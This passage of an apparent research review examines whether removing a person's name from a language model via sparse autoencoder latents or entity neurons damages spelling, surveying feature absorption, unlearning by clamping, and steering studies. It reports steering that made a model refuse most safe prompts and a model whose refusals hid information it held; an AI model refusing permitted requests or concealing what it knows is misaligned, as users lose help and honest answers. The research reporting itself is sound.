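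Across all 49,152 latents, the meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in their directions. The unexplained variance could include more spelling information, such as later letters, or none. Leask and colleagues found that the components closely resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When they replaced the components with the most similar ordinary latents, the meta-SAE became only slightly less accurate. This suggests that the components are not just a product of the second round of training.

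The evidence for "Einstein" is weaker than the evidence for "short". For "short", an ablation showed that the model used the letter information in the latent. The Einstein example makes it plausible that ablating a name's latent would remove letter information, but nobody reports removing the capital-E component from that latent and then asking the model for the first letter of "Einstein".

The capital in the component's description may matter for removals. Names almost always start with a capital letter, so a name's latent is more likely to absorb a feature for capital E than one for E in general. If so, an edit that removed the latent's direction everywhere would affect "Europe" more than "egg". A test using only lowercase words could miss this damage, and so could a repair that protected only one direction per letter.

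### Dictionaries that mix less

Since absorption arises from how SAEs are trained, changing the training might reduce it. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 lower measured absorption rates, though their results depend heavily on the model and settings.

Karvonen and colleagues found that the Matryoshka SAE did best of the designs they tested on Gemma-2-2B. It trains a series of nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activation without using the larger ones. The small dictionaries have too few latents to give every word its own, which encourages them to learn general features. Absorption worsened in every design as the number of latents grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs.

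Some features need more than one direction, such as the months of the year, which form a ring in Mistral-7B. Ordinary SAEs tend to break such a feature into many latents. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) replaced single latents with small groups of directions that switch on together, and limited the number of active groups.

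They compared this design with three others on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, giving each dictionary 24,576 latents. The table shows full absorption, the share of words where all the main first-letter latents are inactive and another latent supplies at least 40% of the letter signal. The columns give the number of latents that may be active on a token.

| Design | 60 active | 120 active | 240 active |
|---|---|---|---|
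| TopK | 22.0% | 22.8% | 17.8% |
| BatchTopK | 14.8% | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| Matryoshka | 19.3% | 35.0% | 46.6% |
| Subspace-based | 16.3% | 8.7% | 7.8% |

With 120 active directions, the subspace-based design cut full absorption to 8.7%, compared with 21.4% for BatchTopK, the best of the other designs. BatchTopK did slightly better with 60 active directions. But on a score that includes partial absorption, the subspace-based design did worse than both TopK and BatchTopK in dictionaries twice as large, except with 240 active directions.

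The improvement came with a small loss of accuracy. When Dalili and Mahdavi replaced GPT-2's activations with the rebuilt ones from the main comparison, the subspace-based design preserved 98.7% of the model's ability to predict text, on a scale where deleting the activations counts as 0%. The other designs preserved 99.6 or 99.7%.

On the larger Mistral-7B, full absorption was 4.4%, compared with 17.0% for an SAE published by other researchers. This comparison is less even because the published SAE used an older design and had twice as many directions, and larger dictionaries usually absorb more.

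The table contradicts earlier findings in two ways. Matryoshka SAEs did worst in most of these tests on GPT-2, though they did best in earlier tests on Gemma-2-2B. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, absorption rose as more latents were allowed to fire, while Chanin and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues found that it fell. Model size may be one reason. Karvonen and colleagues saw very different patterns on Pythia-160M, which is about the size of GPT-2 Small, and suggested that small models represent properties such as spelling less well. The scoring rules also differed. A developer choosing a dictionary for removing names could not safely rely on any one of these rankings.

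Other designs force general and specific latents to fire together. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, arrange latents in a tree and let a specific latent fire only when its more general parent does. They report absorption no higher than in the best existing designs. If "starts with S" were the parent of "Snowden", it would have to fire whenever "Snowden" did. But each latent has only one parent, and a name belongs to several categories. If training placed "Snowden" under a feature for whistleblowers instead, the tree would not stop it from absorbing "starts with S".

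Cao and colleagues also show that two latents can fire together without being related. One of their latents responds mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". The usual test checks only whether the general latent fires whenever the specific one does, so it counted the time latent as the parent of a latent for political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent did fire on those words, but only weakly, and the two had little in common. To avoid this, the tree's training also requires the parent's direction to help rebuild the specific concept. Likewise, overlap between the directions for a name and a letter is better evidence of mixing than the fact that both latents fire on the same token.

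*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a design in which a latent can fire only if two simpler units are both active. On Gemma-2-2B, this design had lower absorption than those it was compared with, with 8 to 64 latents active per token. *C²R* (2026) adds a training penalty that reduces overlap between latents. It had the lowest absorption of the designs tested on Gemma-2-2B and on a model with about 8 billion parameters, and the result held when the training text changed.

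None of this work seems to have tested whether a name can be removed with less damage to its spelling. Lower absorption should help, but a new design could also make the edit less precise. Dalili and Mahdavi found that a single group often represents a whole family of concepts. Across ten families, including countries and US cities, a classifier that read the selected group identified the particular member with 86.2% accuracy on average. If one group represents many cities, ablating it to remove one city would probably affect the others. An editor would have to find the right direction within the group, and Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that their method does not automatically make those directions interpretable.

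### Whether the model mixes them too

An SAE latent can contain both a word and its first letter even if the model doesn't store the two together. In one control, Chanin and colleagues removed the letter component from the "short" latent before ablating it. The remainder made up about 98.6% of the latent's squared length, yet ablating it had no significant effect on the first-letter answer. This suggests that the model stores the letter separately, because ablating so much of the latent should have done some harm if the letter were fused with the rest of the word.

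The probe learned one direction for S from many different words, and that direction worked for "short". This also suggests that the model represents the S in "short" in much the same way as the S in other words, although the SAE assigns it to a different latent.

This interpretation is based on one word and one layer. Chanin and colleagues did not check whether ablating the rest of latent 1085 made the model forget what "short" means, so they did not show that an edit can remove the meaning and keep the letter. They also asked the model only for the first letter, so the result may not hold for the letters that later layers reconstruct.

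Absorption is also irrelevant to edits that do not use an SAE, such as suppressing one of the model's own neurons or changing its weights. If these edits damage spelling, it would have to be because the model uses some of the same neurons or weights for both names and spelling, which absorption scores do not measure.

Names may also differ from ordinary words. The first-letter tests use the whole vocabulary of single tokens, including some surnames, but neither Chanin and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues report results for names separately. The tests do not cover names that span several tokens, as longer names usually do. In those names, the first letter belongs to the first token, but a latent for the whole name may fire only on the last, once the model has processed enough of the name to recognise it. Information about the separate tokens soon fades from that last position, so a latent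 that fires there would have less letter information to absorb. The risk is therefore probably greatest for surnames that the tokenizer keeps as a single token, as it may with "Bush".

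## Locating what a model knows about a named person

Before a model can recall facts about a person whose name spans several tokens, it has to combine those tokens. It processes text from left to right, so at "Barack" it cannot yet use "Obama". Within the name, only the last token's position can draw on all the tokens, and most research on where models store facts about people focuses on that position.

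### Joining the tokens of a name

Each layer of a language model has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier token positions to later ones. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of thousands of neurons, then transforms the information at each position separately. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found neurons in early layers that responded to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian". They called this joining of tokens detokenization, as *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) recounts. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) describes detokenization as the first stage of a model's processing, in which a first and last name, for example, become one entity.

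*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens after the joining, when two GPT models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). Early MLPs add related information at the name's last token. In later layers, attention heads, the separate units that make up attention, carry the relevant fact to the position where the model answers. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from that position to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60%.

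Models can join the pieces of a word within a single layer. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, took words that are normally single tokens and forced models to read them in two pieces, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". They then copied the output of one early attention layer, at the second piece, from the run on "poor" into the run on "error". This moved the model's final representation towards "poor", closing 53% of the gap on average across about 6,400 such pairs in Llama2-7B. The MLP in the same layer then combines the signal from attention with the second piece. They found the same two steps in twelve models, where the process took between one and ten layers. They did not study names, but models seem to process names and split words similarly.

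Once the model has joined the tokens of "poor", the position of the last token, "or", represents the whole word. An edit at that position acts on the whole word's representation, and whether it can damage spelling depends partly on how much information about spelling that representation still holds. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* describes how information about a name's separate tokens fades. This happens at the last position but not at earlier ones, so the model could still look up the first letter of a long name at the name's first token.

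The activations at a name's last token hold enough information for a model to write out many names in full. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, gave these activations back to the model with a trained prompt and no other text. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, compared with 9% of random three-token sequences. How often a name appeared in training text mattered more than how many tokens it had.

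These findings are compatible if the model regenerates a familiar name from its representation of the person instead of reading stored tokens. A removal that weakened this representation could then stop the model from writing the name from memory, for example when someone asks who the 44th US president was. The model might still spell a name that the user has typed, because it can copy the tokens. When Morand and colleagues gave the model the original sentence, it reproduced 93% of the names. They did not remove any names, so these effects of removal are inferred.

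### Neurons that identify an entity

Yona and colleagues found the Obama neuron by looking for single MLP neurons that identify an entity. An MLP neuron responds to a pattern in the residual stream and adds its own fixed direction to the stream, scaled by how strongly it responds. The researchers call a neuron an entity cell if it responds to one entity and adds a direction that helps the model recall facts about that entity.

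They chose 200 popular entities, mostly from PopQA, a collection of factual questions: 48 people, 82 places, 6 organisations and 64 others, including many films. For each, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron's activation at the name's last token. They expressed each activation as a value $z$, the number of standard deviations above or below that neuron's average on 399 general prompts. They then gave each neuron $j$ in layer $\ell$ a stability score,

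$$S_{\ell j}=\frac{(\text{mean of } z_{\ell j})^2}{(\text{standard deviation of } z_{\ell j})+\epsilon},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the prompts about that entity, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron scores highly if it responds strongly to the entity and about equally in every prompt. The neuron with the highest score became the candidate cell.

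In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99% of the candidates were in layers 0 to 5. The score compares neurons in all layers, so the method did not force this result. The result fits the evidence that early layers combine the tokens of a name.

The score alone is weak evidence that a neuron matters, because Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, and two values can be close by chance. A neuron with values of 3.0 and 3.1 would score 186, while one that responds much more strongly, with values of 10 and 12, would score only 121. The more important evidence comes from changing the neurons.

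The candidate for Barack Obama is in layer 2. When Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by −3, the model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. They set the scale using names unfamiliar to the model, so a score of 0.123 means that the model answered almost as if Obama's name were unfamiliar. It could still continue the text fluently.

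They repeated this check for all 200 candidates. In 131 cases, suppressing the neuron caused a substantial loss for its own entity without destabilising the model. The check succeeded less often for people, in 26 of 48 cases. It succeeded for Obama, Trump and Al Gore, but not for George W. Bush, the Burmese politician Aung San Suu Kyi or Vajiralongkorn, the king of Thailand. A developer therefore could not count on finding one neuron that controls what the model knows about a given politician.

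In the test that put "X" in place of a name, Yona and colleagues set the activations at that position to an average over many entities, then activated one entity's neuron to see whether the model could answer questions about that entity. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name. A correct answer began with one of the model's five most likely next tokens in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% when they used the average alone or another entity's neuron. The 63.3% figure is somewhat inflated because they tried nine activation strengths for each entity and kept the best.

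The prompt in this test contained none of the name's letters, so the neuron gave the model access to facts about the person without the spelling of the name. The same set-up could test whether the neuron also gives access to spelling, by activating the Obama neuron at "X" and asking for the first letter of X's surname. Yona and colleagues did not try this.

The results were much weaker in models from other developers. The table shows how many of the 200 candidates passed the suppression check, and how many of those also passed a test of whether activating either the neuron or the five highest-scoring neurons restored facts.

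| Model | Passed when suppressed | Also passed when activated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In OLMo, suppressing a target's neuron also reduced recall about the control entity. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B had the same top neuron as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 neurons passed the suppression check. In the newer Qwen3-8B, the comparison between Obama and Trump was too noisy to be useful, so Yona and colleagues showed London instead, with Paris as the control, but the separation was still less clean. Single neurons that control recall about an entity may therefore be common only in some models, while others may spread the same knowledge over many neurons.

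### Whether a cell tracks the person or the word

If an entity cell responds to a person however the name is written, suppressing it should have little effect on other strings that look similar. Yona and colleagues found some evidence that entity cells respond this way. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, "FBI" and its full form shared another, and "Paris" led to the same neuron in several languages and scripts.

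"Paris" is the most convincing case because writing it in another script replaces all the letters. "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" both start with F, so even a neuron tied to that letter could pass the test. In other developers' models, the top neuron stayed the same in only 30 to 50% of such tests.

These tests measure what activates a neuron, but damage to spelling depends on the neuron's output. A neuron that responds to "Paris" in every script could still have an output direction that encodes the letter P, as an SAE latent does in feature absorption. Ruling this out would require comparing the neuron's output direction with a first-letter probe, or suppressing the neuron and asking the model for the letter.

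An appendix table that lists the neuron for each entity also suggests that some neurons respond to a word rather than to one entity. It gives the same neuron for Troy and Helen of Troy, for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and for Japan and the Empire of Japan. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the method reads activations at the end of the name, so the neuron might be responding to "Troy", "Madrid" or "Japan". This is an inference from the table, and Yona and colleagues do not report it as a finding.

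Shared meaning could also explain these pairs. The Empire of Japan was an earlier form of modern Japan, so a neuron that tracks the country's identity could respond to both names. Texts about the club Atlético de Madrid often concern the city of Madrid. Troy and Helen of Troy are the hardest pair to explain this way because one is a city and the other a person, although the same legend connects them. The neuron passed the suppression check for Troy but not for Helen, so it may give access mainly to facts about the city and respond to Helen's name because it ends in "Troy".

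For the other two pairs, both entities passed. The edit that suppresses facts about Atlético de Madrid therefore also suppresses facts about Madrid, whether the cause is a shared word or a shared meaning. Someone who suppressed facts about the club and checked only an unrelated entity would miss this.

Other entries in the table suggest that the neurons don't respond to spelling alone. Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons, although they end in the same word. The films *Alien* and *Aliens* also have different neurons, although their titles differ by one letter, as do Kansas and Arkansas, which share six letters in a row. Most plausibly, these neurons usually respond to a familiar word or phrase as a unit, and sometimes only to its last word.

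No two people on the list share a surname, so the table cannot show whether the neuron for Barack Obama also responds to Michelle Obama. If it does, suppressing it could also affect the model's knowledge of her.

Other models add much of the information about a word's spelling in their middle layers. If Qwen2.5-7B does the same, and if those layers rely on the word's identity, suppressing the layer 2 neuron that responds to "Obama" could disrupt the model's knowledge of the word's later letters, even though the neuron may not encode any letters itself. The first letter should be less affected, because part of that information is already in the token's embedding, which the edit doesn't change.

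Yona and colleagues judged damage by recall of facts about other entities, scoring the first token of each answer, and did not test spelling. Their main controls, Trump for Obama and Paris for London, share no word or first letter with the target. The results would therefore not have shown a loss limited to other people called Obama or to words that start with O.

### Latents for known and unknown names

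Some SAE latents indicate whether a model can recall facts about a named entity, but not which entity it is. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found such latents in two sizes of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2025). They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They looked for latents that, across all four types of entity, fired at the last token of names in one group but rarely in the other.

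One latent they found in Gemma-2-2B fires on known names such as "Michael Jordan". Another fires on unknown names such as "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". A single extra letter can therefore make Gemma treat a famous name as unfamiliar, whereas Yona and colleagues found that the Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B still ranked first for most misspellings. Both results could hold even in the same model, because a neuron can rank first while responding more weakly to the misspelt name.

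When Ferrando and colleagues steered the model by strengthening the unknown-entity latent, it declined almost every question about entities it did not know. It also declined to say where the basketball star LeBron James was born, a question it could normally answer. Without steering, the model declined to give a date of birth for Wilson Brown, but when they strengthened the known-entity latent, it called him a professional baseball player and invented the date August 1, 1994.

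Steering the unknown-entity latent could suppress a sensitive name by making the model behave as if it had never heard of the person, but the effect depends on pushing the latent far beyond its normal values. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) repeated the steering on 400 questions about unknown entities, and the share the model declined to answer rose from 33% to 79%. They then changed the latent only at the name's last token. Setting it near the top of its normal range raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it higher than any value they had observed without steering raised the share by 12 points.

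Che and Li also tested how much the known-entity latent contributes to recall. They asked the model about the same entity under a common name and a rare one, such as the game "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". With the common name, the latent was more active and the model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher. Copying all the activations at the name's last token from the common-name question into the rare-name one recovered almost the whole gain, but copying only the latent's value recovered none of it. The latent's activity thus depends on how a name is written, but the latent does not carry the facts that the common name helps the model recall.

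An edit to this latent could still affect spelling through attention. Ferrando and colleagues found that strengthening the unknown-entity latent makes later attention heads attend less to the name, especially the heads that retrieve facts. Two of these fact-retrieving heads in Gemma-2-2B are in layers 18 and 20, close to where the model moves first-letter information to the answer position. If steering also weakens the heads that retrieve letters, the model could fail to spell a name even if the name's token still encodes its letters. This is an inference, because Ferrando and colleagues did not test the steered model on spelling.

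## Experiments that ablate, clamp or steer features

In at least one experiment, researchers removed a personal name from a model's internal features and measured the damage to other text. The name was "Julien", which recurs in a collection of translated books.

### Removing the name "Julien"

Wu, Dossou and Liu (2024), in *CodeUnlearn*, trained the language model T5-small to translate books from English into French. They inserted a codebook, a list of 25,000 directions called codes, into the part of the model that reads the English. At every token, the model replaces its activation with the sum of the eight codes that match it best. The later layers learned to work only from these codes, so deleting a code removes whatever it contributed.

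To find the codes for the name "Julien", Wu and colleagues took 500 sentences containing it and made copies with other names in its place. They then deleted every code that appeared significantly more often with "Julien" than with the replacements. This should spare codes that respond to names in general, but it might delete a code for words starting with J, since most of the replacements would start with another letter. Wu and colleagues do not report what the deleted codes represented.

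The strongest setting deleted 255 codes, about 1% of the total. Damage was measured as a share of the translation ability that the training had added to the model. On BLEU, a score that counts word sequences shared with a human translation, sentences containing "Julien" lost 113% of that gain, so the model translated them worse than before the training. Unrelated sentences lost 66%. On the three other scores, which allow for synonyms or compare meaning and fluency, the loss was 135 to 165% for sentences with the name and 64 to 95% for sentences without it.

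Wu and colleagues describe performance on other text as relatively stable, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of two thirds. The damage seems to depend on how many codes they deleted. They removed seven words in separate experiments. Three of the words ("Julien", "love" and "wish") each required deleting more than 200 codes, and removing them reduced the gain in BLEU on unrelated text by 38 to 88%. Removing the other four, including "captain" and "white", reduced it by 10 to 27%.

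Any test sentence without the deleted word counted as unrelated text, so the results cannot show whether the deletion did more damage to words that look like "Julien", such as "July" or "Julia", than to other words. None of the scores measures spelling knowledge.

One example sentence is more relevant to the question of spelling damage. To translate "Julien resumed his narrative" into French, the model must copy the name unchanged. With 16 codes deleted, it wrote "je" ("I") instead of the name. With 52 deleted it wrote "le temps" ("time"), and with 133 it wrote "M. Rochester", a different name. The model could no longer write a name it had just read, but it may not have lost the letters. The deletions may instead have removed the information about which name was in the input, leaving nothing to copy. A first-letter probe on the edited activations could distinguish these explanations.

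In another test, Wu and colleagues removed "love" and found that sentences with "like" also got worse. They counted this as success because the words are related in meaning. But the two words also have the same first letter, last letter and length, so shared spelling could have contributed.

### First letters after removing a country

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma-2-2B for the capital, currency and main language of ten countries, including China and Russia. They edited groups of SAE latents that activate together across several layers. Before the edit, the model answered "Beijing" for China's capital with 97% probability. After they set the China group to zero, its top answers were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome.

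They also gave the model tasks on eight English verbs, including naming the verb's first letter and writing it with a capital. When they zeroed the groups from the country task, accuracy on the verb tasks stayed at 100%. Four of the verbs ("focus", "possess", "sink" and "understand") start with the same letter as at least one of the countries, so a severe loss of F, P, S or U across the vocabulary would probably have lowered the score. The result agrees with the theory that zeroing a latent changes nothing on words that don't activate it.

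This is good evidence that ablating a name can leave a model's knowledge of the first letters of unrelated words intact, but it is a small test. Accuracy would not change if the model's preference for the right letter weakened but that letter still ranked first. The verbs were also lowercase, while a country's latents are more likely to include a feature for a capital letter. Most importantly, Deng and colleagues did not ask for the first letter of "China" after ablating that name, where the theory predicts the loss.

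The reverse edit, zeroing the groups from the verb tasks, did more harm. It lowered accuracy on country facts from 100% to 73%. Some of these groups serve the first-letter task, but others serve synonyms, antonyms and past tenses, so the drop does not show how closely spelling and country facts are connected.

A failed steering experiment hints that word latents may encode letters. Deng and colleagues asked a model for the past tense of "break" and of "hide" while suppressing each verb's latents and strengthening those for "sink". Instead of "sank", the model answered "sought" and "slid". They suggest that the latents chosen for "sink" may represent words that begin with s, which would explain why strengthening them transferred the letter but not the word.

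### Clamping latents to unlearn a topic

Zeroing latents worked for Deng and colleagues, who edited many of them across many layers, but it failed in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, by Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), which confined its edits to one layer. Farrell and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from two small Gemma models. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly with the four options in every possible order, to exclude lucky guesses.

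In the older model, gemma-2b-it, one latent fires on text about natural selection. When this latent was set to zero, the model still answered a question on that subject correctly with over 99% probability. Clamping the latent to −5 wherever it fired changed little, but at about −20 the model switched to a wrong answer, again with over 99% probability. Its accuracy on questions outside biology did not drop at any value down to −30.

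This contrasts with the latent for "short" in Chanin and colleagues' work, where zeroing alone severely weakened the first-letter signal. Facts may survive zeroing because other latents and layers also carry them. If a name's latent holds most of the letter signal but only a small part of the facts, lowering its value until the facts disappear will first erase the letter signal and then start to reverse it. That is an inference from different latents and tasks, and nobody has tracked both losses in one experiment.

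For their main experiment, on the newer gemma-2-2b-it, Farrell and colleagues chose several latents by discarding those that fired often on Wikipedia text and ranking the rest by how often they fired on hazardous biology. If the same filter were used to remove a name, it would discard a general "starts with S" latent, which fires often on ordinary text, and so leave it intact in the model. But it would not discard a name latent that has absorbed the letter, because that latent fires almost only on the name.

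Clamping 10 to 20 latents to negative values removed a large part of the biology knowledge. Farrell and colleagues compared this with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which retrains some of the model's weights to scramble the activations for hazardous text while preserving those for other text. At similar levels of forgetting, clamping reduced accuracy more on questions about US history, geography, computer science and human aging, but it seemed to harm the prediction of ordinary web text less. They concluded that the side effects of clamping were similar to or larger than those of RMU. They measured side effects only on these questions and the web text, not on spelling.

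In one control, whenever a chosen latent fired, they pushed the activation along a random latent's direction instead of the chosen one's. In gemma-2-2b-it, this removed much less biology knowledge than the real edit, so the choice of direction mattered. In gemma-2b-it, it worked about as well as the real edit, which suggests that a strong push in almost any direction was enough to disrupt the answer. A similar disruption at a name's token could damage the spelling even if the name's direction contained no letter information.

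### Clamping only under a stricter condition

In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) argued that the earlier edit by Farrell and colleagues was triggered too easily. That edit clamped a latent whenever its activation was above zero, but activations of exactly zero were rare in the SAE that Khoriaty and colleagues used for gemma-2-2b, so they raised the threshold.

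They tried two versions. Clamp Prime sets the chosen biology latents to a large negative value when they pass the threshold. Refusal Clamp uses the biology latents only as a trigger and changes a different latent, one whose label concerns refusal. To compare methods, they first calculated how much of the model's accuracy above guessing remained:

$$R=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{accuracy after}-0.25}{\text{accuracy before}-0.25}\right).$$

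A tiny minimum value keeps both parts of the fraction above zero. They then combined retention on harmless and hazardous questions into a score that they call alignment,

$$\text{alignment}=R_{\text{harmless}}\times(1-R_{\text{hazardous}}),$$

which is 1 if the model keeps everything harmless and can only guess on the rest. The table gives the best result for each method.

| Method | Hazardous biology | Harmless subjects | Alignment |
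|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.6% | 57.1% | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% | 0.807 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% | 0.796 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% | 0.823 |

Refusal Clamp scores highest because it caused the most forgetting. It also caused the largest loss of harmless knowledge, 3.6 percentage points, while RMU caused none. These figures do not support Khoriaty and colleagues' claim of fewer side effects than RMU. Refusal Clamp's lead of 0.016 is also small, given that the comparison is between the best of many settings. Khoriaty and colleagues measured side effects on the same four kinds of subject as Farrell and colleagues and did not test spelling.

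For a name, a stricter condition should mean fewer edits on the wrong words, but it cannot protect the name itself, because the condition is meant to hold there. Refusal Clamp suggests that an editor could avoid this problem by using a name's latent to detect the name and then changing a direction that contains no letter information. The change would have to be much smaller than in Refusal Clamp, which set its latent to −500. In a small test with adversarial prompts, the edited model produced gibberish about the hazardous topics.

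These edits also leave the knowledge in the weights. Anyone with the model's files can switch the edits off, so they would not help a developer who must remove a name before releasing a model for download.

### Damage to general ability

An edit can harm tasks that have no visible connection to its target. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to refuse dangerous requests more often. They identified the latents that fired when the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, picked the one that raised refusals most, and clamped it to a high value on every token.

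At a value of 12, the model refused 96% of the unsafe prompts in one test, up from 58%, but it also refused 68% of the safe ones, up from 6%. More surprisingly, its general ability fell sharply. Its accuracy dropped from 68.8% to 36.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and from 82.5% to 35.6% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems. At the milder value of 10, it scored 58.6% on MMLU and 70.0% on GSM8K.

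O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so refusals did not cause these losses. Safety as a subject did not cause them either, because strengthening a latent for Western philosophy did similar or greater damage and led the model to credit Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Steering refusal in Llama 3.1 8B also lowered its scores. The researchers measured knowledge, truthfulness and arithmetic but not spelling, and they do not propose a mechanism for the losses.

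Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, got a very different result when they steered GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B away from toxic language by subtracting the directions of toxicity latents. On seven standard benchmarks of general ability, the largest drop was about 6% for GPT-2 and 2% for Gemma, even at the highest steering strength.

Although the benchmark scores were stable, almost everything GPT-2 wrote under constant steering at a strength of 1.5 or more was incoherent, according to a language model that graded 250 samples. Gemma stayed mostly fluent. The benchmarks usually compare the probabilities a model assigns to a few given answers, so a model can keep its score even if it can no longer write a coherent sentence. GPT-2 Small also scores so low on several of these tasks that its accuracy has little room to fall.

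Less sensitive tests may therefore explain part of the contrast with Phi-3 Mini, but not all of it, because Gemma's writing also held up. The edits differed in several ways:

- O'Brien and colleagues forced a latent to be active everywhere, while Goyal and colleagues pushed the model away from one.
- The refusal latent was in layer 6 of Phi-3 Mini's 32 layers, so most of the model had to work with the altered activations. The toxicity latents in Gemma were in layers 10 and 20 of 26.
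- Goyal and colleagues scaled each push to the latent's own maximum activation, while O'Brien and colleagues chose fixed values by trial.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so the cause remains unknown. Removing a name more closely resembles the toxicity experiment, because both suppress a concept rather than force one on. However, stable benchmark scores would not rule out damage, since GPT-2's scores barely changed when its text lost coherence.

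Goyal and colleagues also steered only the tokens where a toxicity latent fired, then asked the instruction-tuned Gemma about the history of swear words and the harm that slurs do. They judged from its answers that the model retained knowledge of these words but sometimes censored or altered them in its output. They considered this ideal. The same behavior could be a fault with a person's name, since many users need the correct name even if the model can still discuss the person.

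In their larger SAE, with about 65,000 latents instead of 16,000, toxicity was split among several latents, and steering with the best single one worked less well. Adding the latents' directions together almost closed the gap. If an editor added the directions of several latents for one name, any first-letter component those directions shared would add up too.

### Layer, strength and misleading labels

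Benchmarks average over many prompts, so they can miss damage to particular words. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined individual latents in Llama 3.1 8B by hand. They give examples rather than benchmark scores, but some of the examples involve spelling.

One latent in layer 29 fires on the token "coff", including in "coffin". A language model that saw text activating the latent labeled it "references to coffee". Ronge and colleagues gave the model containing this latent an unfinished sentence about a funeral at which five people lowered something into the ground. The model continued with "coffin" without steering, and with "casket" when they steered strongly against the latent.

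Similarly, a latent whose label refers to Morocco also fires on words such as "morsel" and "morals". Strengthening it changed the model's example of a North African country from Algeria to Morocco. With the opening "My day starts", strengthening it made the model write about the morning and never mention Morocco. The published examples do not include suppressing this latent, but doing so to remove Morocco could plausibly make the model avoid "morning".

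In the coffin example, steering harmed an unrelated word that shares a piece of text with the target, much as removing George Bush might harm "Shepherd's Bush". This is not feature absorption, because the latent responds to the string wherever it occurs. The steered model avoided the word, but Ronge and colleagues did not ask it to spell "coffin", and it may have been able to. Only two layers run after the latent, so it probably helps to choose the next token rather than to store knowledge about that token.

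An editor cannot rely on labels to avoid such latents. Three latents, in layers 6, 19 and 29, share the label "references to coffee" but fire on different words and steer the model differently. One latent in layer 1 does have a label that mentions both coffee and coffins. Another latent, supposedly about exposure to hazards, also fires on "exposure" in photography, and suppressing it removed the word in that context too. A latent for a surname that is also an ordinary word could have the same problem.

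The right strength is just as hard to predict. A latent about coffee and health made the model name coffee as its favourite drink at a strength of 5. At 6 it named tea, and at 8 its grammar began to fail. A tennis latent changed the favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2. Context also affects when a latent activates. One labelled as referring to wine and coffee did not activate on the word "coffee" alone but did after "cup of", even in "cup of poison".

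Ronge and colleagues found that steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it often did little. When someone removes a name from Gemma-2-2B, editing the name's token after about layer 18 should mostly preserve the model's knowledge of its first letter, but may be too late to remove the facts associated with the name.

Researchers usually find side effects by steering a model and then testing it. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to predict them from the SAE before any intervention. Measuring how much a name's direction overlaps with first-letter directions would give a similar kind of prediction for spelling.

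### Political and copyright features

Some latents affect a model's political stance. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) looked for latents that exist in one model but not another. They used a crosscoder, which resembles an SAE but learns a single dictionary for two models. They reserved a small part of the dictionary for each model alone, so that differences would show up there.

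A comparison of Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct revealed a latent in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer questions about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the latent made it produce something like propaganda. Steering against the latent produced a more truthful answer, so the model still held information that its refusal had hidden.

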